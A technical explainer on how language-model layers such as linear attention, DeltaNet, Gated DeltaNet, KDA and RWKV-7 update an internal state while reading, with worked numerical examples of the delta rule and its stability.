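# How Language Models Adapt Their Internal State During Inference, and How Robust That Adaptation Is

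## What changes inside a language model while it reads

A language model is a program that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes at each position how probable every token in that vocabulary is to come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the tokens that actually follow in a large body of text get high probability. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed after training, yet the model's predictions on the last page of a story can depend on a name that appeared only on the first. The model must therefore have an internal state that changes as it reads. In some models this state is a list that grows with the text. Others rewrite a fixed-size block of numbers at every token, which takes less computation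 but leaves it uncertain how much information about the text is kept.

Researchers score predictions by next-token loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) ran a model with frozen weights over 100 old books and recorded an average loss of 2.26 nats per token, a perplexity of about 9.6. A loss of 2.20 would give a perplexity of 9.0.

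### Storing every pair, or adding the pairs up

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of many layers. The layers that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones are called attention layers. An attention layer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies it by three trained matrices to get three more vectors, called the key, the value and the query. The layer writes the value to the address given by the key and reads from the address given by the query.

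*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes how full attention processes each new token. The model first adds the token's key and value to a store of all the earlier ones. It then takes the dot product of the token's query with every stored key, which gives a high score when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, with a disproportionately large share going to the highest scores. The output is the weighted average of the stored values.

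Engineers call the store the key-value cache. It keeps every pair separate, and Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, attribute the strength of full attention to this nearly lossless recall. But the model has to go through the whole cache for every new token, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total work grows with the square of the length.

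Linear attention comes from taking the softmax away. The output at step t is then a plain sum over the past, in which each value vᵢ counts in proportion to the match between its key kᵢ and the current query qₜ. In such a sum one can multiply the values with their keys first and bring in the query at the end:

yₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ = Wₜqₜ

Each product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix with one row for every entry of the value and one column for every entry of the key, and Wₜ is the sum of these matrices so far. To take in a new token the layer adds one more,

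Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

and can then throw the key and the value away. Suppose that keys and values have 128 entries each. The matrix holds 16,384 numbers whether the text has ten tokens or a million. A cache with vectors of the same size passes that figure at the 65th token and holds 25.6 million numbers at the 100,000th.

This saving makes retrieval less precise when keys overlap. Suppose a model stores v₁ under k₁ and v₂ under k₂, with both keys of length one. If the keys are orthogonal, a query equal to k₁ returns exactly v₁. If their dot product is 0.3, the same query returns v₁ + 0.3v₂, and the matrix keeps no record of which part came from which pair. This mixing is called interference. A cache would keep the pairs separate, but Irie and Gershman point out that this is not enough, because without the softmax, a store that keeps every pair computes the same outputs as the fixed matrix. Full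 attention is precise because it keeps the pairs separate and also selects sharply among them, while linear attention does neither.

Practical versions pass keys and queries through another function before using them. Early ones also divided the output by a running total, a step that later models dropped without harm. The purely additive form still performed much worse than full attention, so researchers looked for better ways to write to the state.

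### State, slow weights and fast weights

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes all layers of this kind as having three parts: a starting state, a rule that updates the state with each token, and a rule that computes an output from the state. The state is whatever the model rewrites as it reads one sequence and normally discards afterwards. It is the cache in full attention, the matrix W in linear attention, and a single vector in an older recurrent network, which passes a summary of the past from step to step.

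Slow weights are the trained parameters, which stay fixed during inference. They include the three matrices that produce keys, values and queries. Fast weights are a state that has the form of a weight matrix or a small network. The matrix W qualifies because it multiplies incoming vectors, as an ordinary network layer does, but the model uses the slow weights to compute W's entries from the text.

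Sun and colleagues took this further with the test-time training (TTT) layer, whose state is itself a small model, either a linear map or a two-layer network. Each update to the state is a step of gradient descent, which adjusts the small model's weights to reduce its error in predicting a token's value from its key. This inner training runs while the model reads and changes only the state. The outer training is ordinary training, finished beforehand, and sets everything else, including the projections that determine what the small model has to predict.

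Networks with weights that change on two timescales are older than the transformer. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied a network in which each connection had a slow and a fast weight, added together. Both learned by the same gradient descent at different rates, and Irie and Gershman note that nothing in the network learned how to change the fast weights. In 1991 and 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a slow network that learned to do this, programming a fast network by adding products of two vectors to its weights. Linear attention was developed separately in 2020 to make transformers cheaper. A year later, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the two systems were the same apart from a normalizing term. They also replaced the additive write with the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the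 new value and what the fast weight matrix already returns for that key, and called the resulting layer DeltaNet. A successor, Gated DeltaNet, adds a factor that shrinks old content. Tandon and colleagues cite Kimi Linear as its test at large scale, and Saka (2026) reports in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* that the open models Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 use Gated DeltaNet in three of every four blocks.

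### What "without weight updates" means

Whether such a model changes its weights while it reads depends on whom one asks. Sun and colleagues insist that the inner weights of a TTT layer are "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey, cite the same work as a method that "updates part of the parameters at inference time". Both descriptions fit the same equations, so the word alone settles nothing. Three questions do more:

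1. Does the quantity return to its starting value for each new sequence?
2. Does a rule fixed in training write it?
3. Do the pretrained parameters stay untouched?

An attention cache meets every condition because it starts empty, trained projections supply its contents, and no parameter changes. A DeltaNet matrix also meets them. Schlag and colleagues set it to zero at the start, and it changes only through keys, values and write strengths that the slow weights compute. The TTT layer is a less obvious case because outer training may also learn the small model's starting point, W₀, which makes W₀ a parameter. But the gradient steps produce later values W₁, W₂ and so on without changing W₀, which is used again as the starting point for the next text.

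Unlike adaptation through a model's internal state, dynamic evaluation changes the pretrained parameters by continuing to train them on the test text. It scores each segment before training on it, so the model is always tested on text it has not yet learned from. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) credits the idea, for neural language models, to Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2010. Resetting the parameters is optional, and Rannen-Triki and colleagues ran the method both with and without a return to the starting weights at each new book. The update rule is not learned during pretraining, since the experimenter chooses the optimizer and step size afterwards. Saka, for instance, takes one gradient step per 128 tokens on one matrix in each of the last quarter of the model's blocks, at a rate tuned for each model. The method is a useful comparison because any improvement from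 these added gradient steps is something the model's own state had not already supplied.

Two recent designs change some of the model's weights as it reads. In-Place TTT (Feng, Luo and colleagues, *In-Place Test-Time Training*, 2026) rewrites the last matrix of existing feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token by itself, and restores the pretrained values when a new document begins. TTT-E2E, from Tandon and colleagues, updates feedforward layers in the last quarter of the transformer blocks by taking gradient steps on the next-token loss itself.

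| Quantity | Reset for each sequence | Rule fixed in training | Pretrained parameters untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention cache | yes, to empty | yes | yes |
| DeltaNet matrix | yes, to zero | yes | yes |
| TTT layer's small network | yes, to W₀ | yes | yes |
| In-Place TTT | yes, to pretrained values | yes | overwritten, then restored |
| TTT-E2E | yes, to trained values | yes | overwritten, then restored |
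| Dynamic evaluation | optional | no | no |

For the borderline designs, the table's last column depends partly on how the changes are stored. In the formula of Feng and colleagues, the working matrix always equals the pretrained matrix plus a sum of writes, so an engineer could leave the pretrained matrix unchanged and store the sum separately as a state that starts at zero. The same approach would work for dynamic evaluation with resets, and Rannen-Triki and colleagues describe online adaptation as turning parameters into changing states. But storing the writes separately cannot replace an outer training that included them. Tandon and colleagues took a transformer without any attention layers, which therefore had no memory of earlier tokens, and let it take gradient steps as it read sequences of 128 tokens. With ordinary pretraining, the steps barely helped. When training had optimized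 the starting weights for the loss after such steps, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention. This is a toy experiment, but it suggests that the table's middle column matters more than its last.

Hou and colleagues use the term inference-time continual learning only for information that the system writes back and that influences later behavior. The state meets this definition within one text, but it is lost at the reset before the next one unless the operator has saved it.

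### Robust against what

The model uses a fixed rule to write every token into its state, whether or not the text resembles anything in the training data. This adaptation is robust to the extent that the state keeps improving predictions when conditions are worse than in training. Conditions commonly become worse in five ways.

The text may contain many competing facts. Keys with 128 entries allow at most 128 directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer stores more associations than that, some of them will interfere. The layer must also keep facts that are still true (retention) and replace those that have changed (revision), and these two goals conflict.

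The text may be longer than any in training. A fixed-size state doesn't fill up as a list can, so the model can keep processing tokens, but after enough of them the matrix may take on values that the slow weights were never trained to read.

The topic or domain of the text may change between training and use, or partway through a single input, as when contracts are followed by computer code. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. In a recurrent model, the distribution of states can shift as well as that of the incoming tokens.

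A cache stores each key-value pair once, but each state is computed from the previous one, so rounding errors can carry over from step to step and build up. Small updates may also be lost entirely. In dynamic evaluation, Saka found that updates about a ten-thousandth the size of the weights were lost in 16-bit arithmetic, and had to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights to accumulate them.

The remaining condition is hostile text. An attacker who can only supply input has no access to the slow weights, but the write rule updates the state with each token of that input, and the model then processes all later text using the altered state.

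How well a model handles any of these depends on its update rule. Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent layer, shrinks its old matrix by a factor and adds the new key-value pair. A delta-rule layer, as in DeltaNet, first subtracts what the matrix already returns for that key. A hybrid model mixes layers that have fixed-size states with full-attention layers, which may recover information the states have lost. If Mamba-2 fails, a DeltaNet model may fail too, but it has to be tested separately.

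The phrase "long-tail context" has two meanings. It can refer to rare associations, which are facts that a text mentions once or seldom while other material dominates, or to the far end of a long input, tens of thousands of tokens in. These don't always coincide, since a rare association may appear in the second sentence of a short prompt, and the hundred-thousandth token of a novel may concern a character who appears on every page. A model can therefore do well on one and poorly on the other. In Tandon and colleagues' experiments with 128,000-token texts, TTT-E2E had a lower next-token loss than full attention throughout the text, including at the far end. However, it retrieved a single passkey hidden in a text of that length in 6% of cases, compared with 99% for full attention.

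## How the delta rule writes and corrects an association

Linear attention only adds to its state matrix, so when the text mentions a fact three times, the model stores it three times and a query for it returns three times the value. If the text then revises the fact, the query returns a sum of the old and new values. The delta rule prevents both errors by reading the state before writing to it. Widrow and Hoff published the rule in 1960, and it had long been a standard tool in signal processing when Schlag and colleagues used it to write to the state of a language model.

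### Read, compare, scale, write

Recent papers call the state matrix S and keep the letter W for slow weights. At each token the slow weights compute a key k, a value v and a write strength β, along with the query. The layer then updates its state in four steps:

1. Read. It multiplies the old state by the new key, which gives the value that a query at this address would return now: v_old = Sₜ₋₁k.
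2. Compare. It subtracts this from the value it should return, which gives the error v − v_old.
3. Scale. It multiplies the error by β.
4. Write. It multiplies the scaled error by the key, as linear attention does with the value itself, and adds the resulting matrix to the state.

In one line, the update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(v − Sₜ₋₁k)kᵀ

Reading the new state at the same key shows what the write achieved. If the key has length one, then kᵀk = 1 and

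Sₜk = v_old + β(v − v_old) = (1 − β)v_old + βv

The address now returns a weighted average of the old value and the new one. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 the new value replaces the old completely. If the state already returns the correct value, the error is zero, so writing the same fact again changes nothing.

Schlag and colleagues compute β by multiplying the token's vector by a trained row of weights and passing the result through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They note that β depends only on the layer's current input, but above the first layer this input carries information from earlier tokens. A layer usually runs several smaller states, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own β, so one head can overwrite an association while another keeps it. Some papers call β a learning rate because the write equals one step of gradient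 descent on the squared error.

Multiplying out the brackets separates the treatment of old content from the addition of new content:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The second term is linear attention's write, scaled by β. Whatever the rule does to old content happens in the transition matrix I − βkkᵀ. For any query q, the old content now contributes

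Sₜ₋₁q − β(kᵀq)Sₜ₋₁k

A query orthogonal to k has kᵀq = 0 and returns the same value as before. A query equal to k returns the old value times 1 − β. Queries in between are affected in proportion to their overlap with k. When keys have 128 entries, a write with β = 1 clears the direction of k and preserves the 127 directions orthogonal to it.

The write therefore erases what was stored along the direction of the new key k, including part of any earlier association whose key had a component along k. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) describes the pure delta rule as updating specific content "without affecting other information", but under the formula, this holds only when the other keys are at right angles to k.

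### Two overlapping keys

A small example shows how much overlap between keys can change a stored value. Suppose each key has two entries and each value is a single number, so the state is a row of two numbers that starts at (0, 0). The text first supplies the key k₁ = (1, 0) with value 1, then the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with value 0. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6.

Linear attention writes 1 × (1, 0) for the first pair. For the second, it adds 0 × k₂, which changes nothing. A query for k₂ then returns 0.6, although the second pair's value is 0.

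The delta rule with β = 1 makes the same first write, because an empty state returns 0 and the error equals the whole value. At the second pair, the state returns 0.6 for k₂, so the error is −0.6. The rule adds −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48), which changes the state to (0.64, −0.48). A query for k₂ now returns the correct value, 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0. But the correction also lowers the value returned for k₁ from 1 to 0.64. This drop of 0.36 is the size of the correction (0.6) times the overlap between the keys (0.6).

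A weaker write disturbs the first association less but only partly corrects the second. With β = 0.5 at the second pair, the state becomes (0.82, −0.24). The query for k₁ then returns 0.82, and the query for k₂ returns 0.3, half of the original error.

The state could have stored both facts, since the row (1, −0.75) returns exactly 1 for k₁ and exactly 0 for k₂. The delta rule did not produce this row because each write corrects only the current pair, regardless of the effect on earlier ones. If the text repeated both pairs in the same order, the value returned for k₁ would rise to 0.87 after the second pass and 0.95 after the third. The order also matters, because if the pair with value 0 had come first, the state would have ended at (1, 0), which returns the exact value for k₁ but 0.6 for k₂, as in linear attention. With β = 1, the most recent pair is always exact, but each write can introduce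 errors in earlier pairs, and these errors add up over many writes.

Now suppose the text revises the first fact, so that k₁ has the value 2.

| After writing | Linear attention: state | Returns for k₁ | Returns for k₂ | Delta rule, β = 1: state | Returns for k₁ | Returns for k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ with value 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| k₂ with value 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
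| k₁ with value 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.8 | (2, −0.48) | 2 | 0.82 |

Linear attention returns 3 for k₁, a value that appears nowhere in the text. The delta rule reads 0.64 for k₁ and adds the missing 1.36, so k₁ then returns 2. Because the two keys overlap by 0.6, this update also raises the value returned for k₂ by 1.36 × 0.6, or about 0.82. The result for k₂ is still closer to the true value of 0 than linear attention's 1.8.

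Mamba-2 multiplies the old matrix by a decay gate α, so starting from (1, 0), it would return α + 2 for the revised key. This is correct only if α is zero, which would also delete every other association in the matrix.

### Why keys need a fixed length

So far every key has had length one. For a key of any other length, the layer writes the scaled error times kᵀ, and reading this back at k multiplies it by the squared length ‖k‖². The error left after the write is

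v − Sₜk = (1 − β‖k‖²)(v − Sₜ₋₁k)

*One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) derives this factor for a later version of the rule. Each repeat of the same pair multiplies the error by this factor again. The error shrinks only when the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires β‖k‖² to lie between 0 and 2.

If β = 0.6 and the key has length 1, each write multiplies the error by 0.4, so three writes reduce it to 6.4% of its original size. If the key has length 2, its squared length is 4 and the factor is 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4. Each write then overshoots the target by 1.4 times the previous error. An error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74. After ten writes it is about 29 times its original size, so a text that repeated one phrase could ruin the state.

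Training might lead the slow weights to pair long keys with small values of β, but this would not be guaranteed on unfamiliar text. Rescaling every key to a fixed length prevents overshooting on any text. Schlag and colleagues made all entries of the key positive and then divided them by their sum. This keeps the key's length at or below one, so no write can overshoot, but the length still depends on how evenly the total is spread across the entries. A write with β = 1 corrects the whole error if one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, but less than 1% of it if all 128 entries are equal, because each entry is then 1/128 and the squared length is also 1/128.

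Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, instead divided each key by its Euclidean length, so that a given β corrects the same fraction of the error for every key. In models with 340 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens, this change lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 31.1 to 28.0 and raised accuracy on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, from 14.5% to 23.8%. They also replaced the function applied to keys before the division with SiLU, which multiplies each entry by its own sigmoid. They preferred SiLU, but its advantage was small and inconsistent, with perplexity slightly worse at 28.2 and SWDE accuracy better at 26.4%. Irie and Gershman recommend combining SiLU with Euclidean normalization for models of this type.

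Real text rarely produces the same key-value pair many times in a row. Song and Chen measured the distance between consecutive pairs in a trained 340-million-parameter model, using the larger of the distances between their keys and between their values. On their scale, identical vectors have distance 0 and perpendicular vectors of equal length have distance 1.41. The averages in the three layers they examined ranged from 1.08 to 1.27, so consecutive pairs were usually quite different.

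Stability must therefore hold for changing keys too. With keys of length one and β between 0 and 2, the update is stable in the sense that no order of keys can amplify what the state already contains. The transition matrix multiplies the part of a vector along k by a number between −1 and 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't make any vector longer. New writes can still make the state grow. In the two-number example, if every new key were at a right angle to the current state, a hundred writes of value 1 would bring the state to length 10. This growth slows over time, whereas the error in the unstable case multiplies at every step.

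Values of β above 1 overshoot the target but remain stable up to 2, and some models use this range on purpose. With β = 2 and a value of zero, a write reverses the sign of the state's content along k. The state (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0) after one such write at k₁ and returns to (1, 0) after another, so its sign shows whether the number of writes was odd or even. With β between 0 and 1, the transition matrix can shrink old content along k but cannot reverse it. Irie and Gershman recommend doubling the sigmoid, so that β ranges from 0 to 2, because reversal lets the layer carry out more kinds of computation.

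### Clearing the state with a decay gate

DeltaNet can change only one direction of its state per token. When an unrelated document begins, the old content remains until new keys happen to point in the same directions. Emptying a matrix with 128 independent directions takes at least 128 writes. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh suggest that this is why DeltaNet did well on synthetic recall tests but only moderately on real tasks.

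Their layer, Gated DeltaNet, takes over the decay gate from Mamba-2. The slow weights compute a number α between 0 and 1 for each token, and the layer shrinks the whole state by that factor before making a delta-rule write:

S̄ = αSₜ₋₁
Sₜ = S̄ + β(v − S̄k)kᵀ

Multiplying this out gives Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ. The layer reduces to DeltaNet when α = 1. When α is near 0, it discards nearly all of the previous state in one step and then writes the new pair.

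Gated DeltaNet computes the error after the decay, and this order affects the result. Irie and Gershman list a variant that shrinks the state in the same way but compares the new value with what the state returned before shrinking. Suppose a key currently returns 1, its new value is 2, α is 0.5 and β is 1. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the old value to 0.5, adds an error of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and ends at the new value, 2. The variant also shrinks the old value to 0.5, but it adds an error of 2 − 1 = 1 and ends at 1.5.

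Decay also weakens facts that are still true. If α were 0.99 at every token, an association would keep 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. To remember anything over a long text, the model must keep α very close to 1 except where forgetting is useful. In tests of 1.3-billion-parameter models, Yang and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet retrieved a passkey from 8,000 tokens slightly less often than DeltaNet (91.8% against 98.8%). In a harder test, with a number hidden in 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet succeeded in 92.2% of cases and DeltaNet in 18.6%.

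### A separate decay for each channel

A single α shrinks the whole matrix at one rate. If some associations should last for thousands of tokens and others for ten, no value of α suits both. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the layer introduced with the Kimi Linear model, replaces the single number with a list that has one decay factor for each entry of the key. These entries are also called channels, and each corresponds to one column of the state. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, set KDA beside the earlier rules. With the factors placed on the diagonal of a matrix D, its update is

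S̄ = Sₜ₋₁D
Sₜ = S̄ + β(v − S̄k)kᵀ

Making all the factors equal turns KDA back into Gated DeltaNet.

Decaying channels at different rates can, however, change an association that no token mentioned, because one association can span several channels. In the earlier example, the state (0.64, −0.48) returned 0 for k₂ because the two channels' contributions, 0.384 and −0.384, cancelled. A single decay factor shrinks both contributions equally, so they still cancel. But if the first channel keeps its full strength and the second loses half, the state becomes (0.64, −0.24), and a query for k₂ returns 0.19. For uneven decay to help, the slow weights presumably have to learn keys that put lasting and temporary information in different channels.

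### Separate control of erasing and writing

In every delta-rule update described so far, the write strength β sets both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it adds. After the update, a key of length one returns (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new one, so the layer can't erase half of the old value and still write all of the new one.

Gated DeltaNet-2 gives the two operations their own gates. An erase gate b contains a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the key, and a write gate w contains one for each entry of the value. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the layer forms an erase key e = b ⊙ k and a gated value z = w ⊙ v. It then applies KDA's decay and writes

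Sₜ = S̄ + (z − S̄e)kᵀ

If all entries of b are equal and all entries of w are equal, reading with a key of length one returns (1 − b) times the decayed old value plus w times the new one. Setting b = 1 and w = 0 erases the old value without writing a new one. With b = 0 and w = 1, the layer adds the new value without erasing the old one, as linear attention does. If b and w both equal β, the layer is KDA.

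In training experiments, Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that reducing the erase gate to a single number per token hurt the model more than doing the same to the write gate. They also trained a version that kept both gates but did not subtract old content, and its accuracy on three retrieval tests was 7 to 18 points lower. This version had the same number of parameters and the same state size, so the result is good evidence that reading before writing helps beyond what flexible gates provide.

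The extra freedom removes the stability guarantee. Because the erase gate can hide part of the key, S̄e may differ greatly from what the state returns for k. For example, a full read of the state (1, −0.6) with the key (0.6, 0.8) would return 0.12. With an erase gate of (1, 0), the gated read ignores the second channel and returns 0.6. If the value is 0 and there is no decay, the layer subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and the state becomes (0.64, −1.08). If the next token has the key (0.8, 0.6) and the erase gate (0, 1), again with value 0 and no decay, the gated read returns −0.65 and the correction takes the state to (1.16, −0.69). These two writes of zero have made the state about 16% larger. Ten repetitions of the pair would make it roughly four times as large, although every key has length one and every gate lies within its permitted range.

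Under KDA's rule, with β between 0 and 1, two writes of zero can never enlarge the state. In Gated DeltaNet-2, normalizing the keys no longer rules out such growth for every possible text. But decay can counteract the growth, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with up to 31.6 billion parameters, so ordinary text may seldom or never produce a sequence of writes that causes it.

### Different keys for erasing and writing

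The layers described so far write new content along the same key whose old content they correct. RWKV-7, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, loosens this connection. It uses a removal key r, scaled to length one, and a replacement key p. In the notation used for the other layers, the update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(D − r(a ⊙ r)ᵀ) + vpᵀ

D again holds one decay factor per channel. The vector a holds a separate write strength for each channel and controls how strongly the layer removes what it reads at r. The layer writes the new value at address p. DeltaNet is the special case where D is the identity matrix, every entry of a is β, r = k and p = βk.

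When the removal key r differs from the write key p, one token can move an association from one key to another. Suppose the state is (1, 0), which returns 1 for k₁, and there is no decay. If r is k₁, all entries of a are 1, p is k₂ and the new value is 1, the first term of the update empties the state and the second writes (0.6, 0.8). The value 1 is now stored under k₂. DeltaNet would need two writes to do this, one to erase the old association and one to add the new one.

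RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet-2 also put their per-channel gates in different places. Gated DeltaNet-2 restricts which channels the layer reads when it estimates the old value, then subtracts that estimate along the full key. RWKV-7 reads with the full removal key but restricts which channels it subtracts from. It also reads the state before decay, as in the variant of Gated DeltaNet that Irie and Gershman list, so when decay and removal are both strong at the same token, it can subtract more than remains after decay.

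### Training in chunks

During training, a program has to process billions of tokens, and the delta rule seems to force it to do so one at a time, because each write depends on what the previous writes left in the state. Schlag and colleagues trained DeltaNet in this sequential way, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle. In their work on parallel training, Yang and colleagues started from the fact that the state is always a sum of products uᵢkᵢᵀ, as in linear attention, except that a corrected value uᵢ replaces the original value:

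uᵢ = βᵢ(vᵢ − Σⱼ uⱼ(kⱼᵀkᵢ)), summed over all earlier tokens j

In the two-key example, u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 0 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.6, and adding 1 × k₁ and −0.6 × k₂ gives (0.64, −0.48) as before. The formula uses only the dot products between keys, so the program doesn't have to compute the state after every token. It divides the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, and finds all the corrected values in a chunk together by solving a small system of linear equations, mostly with large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Only the state at the end of each chunk passes to the next, so a text of 4,096 tokens in chunks of 64 takes 64 sequential steps instead of 4,096. Apart from rounding, the result is identical to that of the token-by-token rule. Yang and colleagues used this method to train a DeltaNet with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Gated DeltaNet, KDA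 and Gated DeltaNet-2 also have chunked forms, because their decay factors and gates depend on the tokens, not on the state, so each update is still linear in the state.

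## The state update as online gradient descent

Each delta-rule write is also one step of gradient descent on a small regression problem, where each key is an input, its value is the target, and the state is the model that learns to map keys to values. The problem is "online" because the pairs arrive one at a time and the layer discards each pair after using it. This view lets researchers use stronger optimizers and proven guarantees from older fields, although the guarantees don't cover everything good memory requires.

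### Two inner losses and their update rules

For one pair, the squared-error inner loss is

ℓ(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

The entry of S in row i and column j multiplies the key's jth entry and adds the result to the ith entry of the output. A small change to it therefore changes the loss at a rate equal to the output's ith error times the key's jth entry. Together these rates form the gradient, (Sk − v)kᵀ. Gradient descent subtracts β times the gradient:

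Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − β(Sₜ₋₁k − v)kᵀ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(v − Sₜ₋₁k)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, with the write strength as the learning rate.

*Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (Lai, Kang and colleagues, 2025) derives linear attention in the same way from a different loss, the negative dot product of the returned value and the correct one, −⟨Sk, v⟩. Its gradient is −vkᵀ, so a step of size 1 adds vkᵀ to the state. This gradient does not depend on the old state, and the loss has no minimum, because enlarging a state that already returns the right value lowers the loss further. Linear attention therefore stores a fact three times when the text mentions it three times.

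A decay gate corresponds to a penalty on the size of the state. Adding (λ/2)‖S‖² to either loss, where ‖S‖² is the sum of the state's squared entries, also multiplies the old state by 1 − βλ at each step. With the squared error, this gives the variant that compares the new value with what the state returned before it shrank. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) shows that rescaling β and the value turns this variant into Gated DeltaNet.

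They also derive linear attention from the squared error. If the state starts at zero, the error for each pair equals its value v, so a single gradient step on the summed loss of all pairs so far gives Σvkᵀ, the linear attention state. Since two different inner losses lead to the same layer, we can't tell from its formula alone which problem, if any, a trained model is solving.

### Test-time regression

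Wang and colleagues describe a layer's work as fitting a function m to the pairs read so far and then evaluating it at the query. The function should approximately minimize

½ Σᵢ γᵢ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

Wang and colleagues keep the squared error fixed and leave the designer three choices: the memory's form, which is the class of functions that m may come from; the optimizer, which searches for the minimum; and the rule for forgetting, which is set by the weights γᵢ and determines how much old pairs count. Making the inner loss a fourth choice allows the framework to cover the dot-product derivation too.

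Full attention also fits this scheme, with the whole list of key-value pairs as its memory. For each query, it finds the vector with the smallest total squared error to the stored values, where each value's error is weighted by how similar its key is to the query. This vector matches the weighted average that attention returns, and the match is exact when keys and queries have length one.

If the keys cover every direction, the exact solution for a matrix memory with equal weights is GH⁻¹, where G is linear attention's sum Σvkᵀ and H is the sum Σkkᵀ. Linear attention leaves out H⁻¹, so it gives the exact solution only if the keys are at right angles and have length one. In the earlier example, with value 1 at k₁ = (1, 0) and value 0 at k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), G is (1, 0) and GH⁻¹ is (1, −0.75). This row returns both values exactly, and the delta rule did not reach it in one pass.

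Even an exact least-squares fit to all past pairs can predict new ones poorly if the process generating them changes. Wang and colleagues generated sequences of 256 keys with 64 entries each, in which every value was the next key, rescaled to length one. After 64 steps, the process became slower and more predictable. Equally weighted least squares kept a high error through the remaining 192 steps because it still gave the first 64 pairs full weight. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new queries. No layer in this test had trained parameters, and a trained decay gate might have learned when to discard the early pairs.

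### Stronger optimizers for a matrix

An ordinary gradient step uses the slope at the old state, and it can overshoot when the key is long. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, instead define the new state as the matrix S that minimizes

‖S − Sₜ₋₁‖² + δ‖Sk − v‖²

The first term penalizes change and the second penalizes error on the new pair. (In the full version, each row of the state has its own δ.) The solution is the delta rule with a write strength of δ/(1 + δ‖k‖²). Optimization researchers call this an implicit step because it is a gradient step that uses the slope at the new state. It multiplies the error by 1/(1 + δ‖k‖²), which is always between 0 and 1. For a key of length 2 and a strength of 0.6, the ordinary rule multiplies the error by −1.4, while the implicit step multiplies it by 0.29.

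Liu and colleagues trained an approximation of this rule. To process tokens in parallel, they kept only the diagonal of kkᵀ, so their model shrinks each channel separately. In the two-key example, an exact write of strength 0.5 at k₂ halved the returned value from 0.6 to 0.3. The diagonal version changes the state from (1, 0) to (0.82, 0), which lowers that value only to 0.49. The trained model is therefore closer to linear attention with a key-dependent decay than to the delta rule. At 1.3 billion parameters, it used training text 1.8 times as efficiently as Mamba, but this result does not show how well the exact implicit step would perform.

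Penalizing change to the matrix also does not specifically protect old facts. The smallest change to (1, 0) that makes k₂ return 0 has length 0.6, but it lowers the value at k₁ to 0.64. Changing (1, 0) to (1, −0.75) also makes k₂ return 0 and preserves the value at k₁, but this change has length 0.75. To find it, the layer needs a record of the directions of earlier keys.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, keep this record in a second matrix:

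Gₜ = αGₜ₋₁ + βvkᵀ
Hₜ = αHₜ₋₁ + βkkᵀ

The layer returns G(H + Λ)⁻¹q for a query q, where Λ is a trained diagonal matrix that keeps the inverse stable. The matrix G(H + Λ)⁻¹ minimizes the squared error over all the pairs so far, with older pairs weighted down by the decay gates, plus a penalty on large entries. The delta rule takes one gradient step on the latest pair only. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their layer can therefore store a new association in one presentation, while DeltaNet generally needs several to reduce its error.

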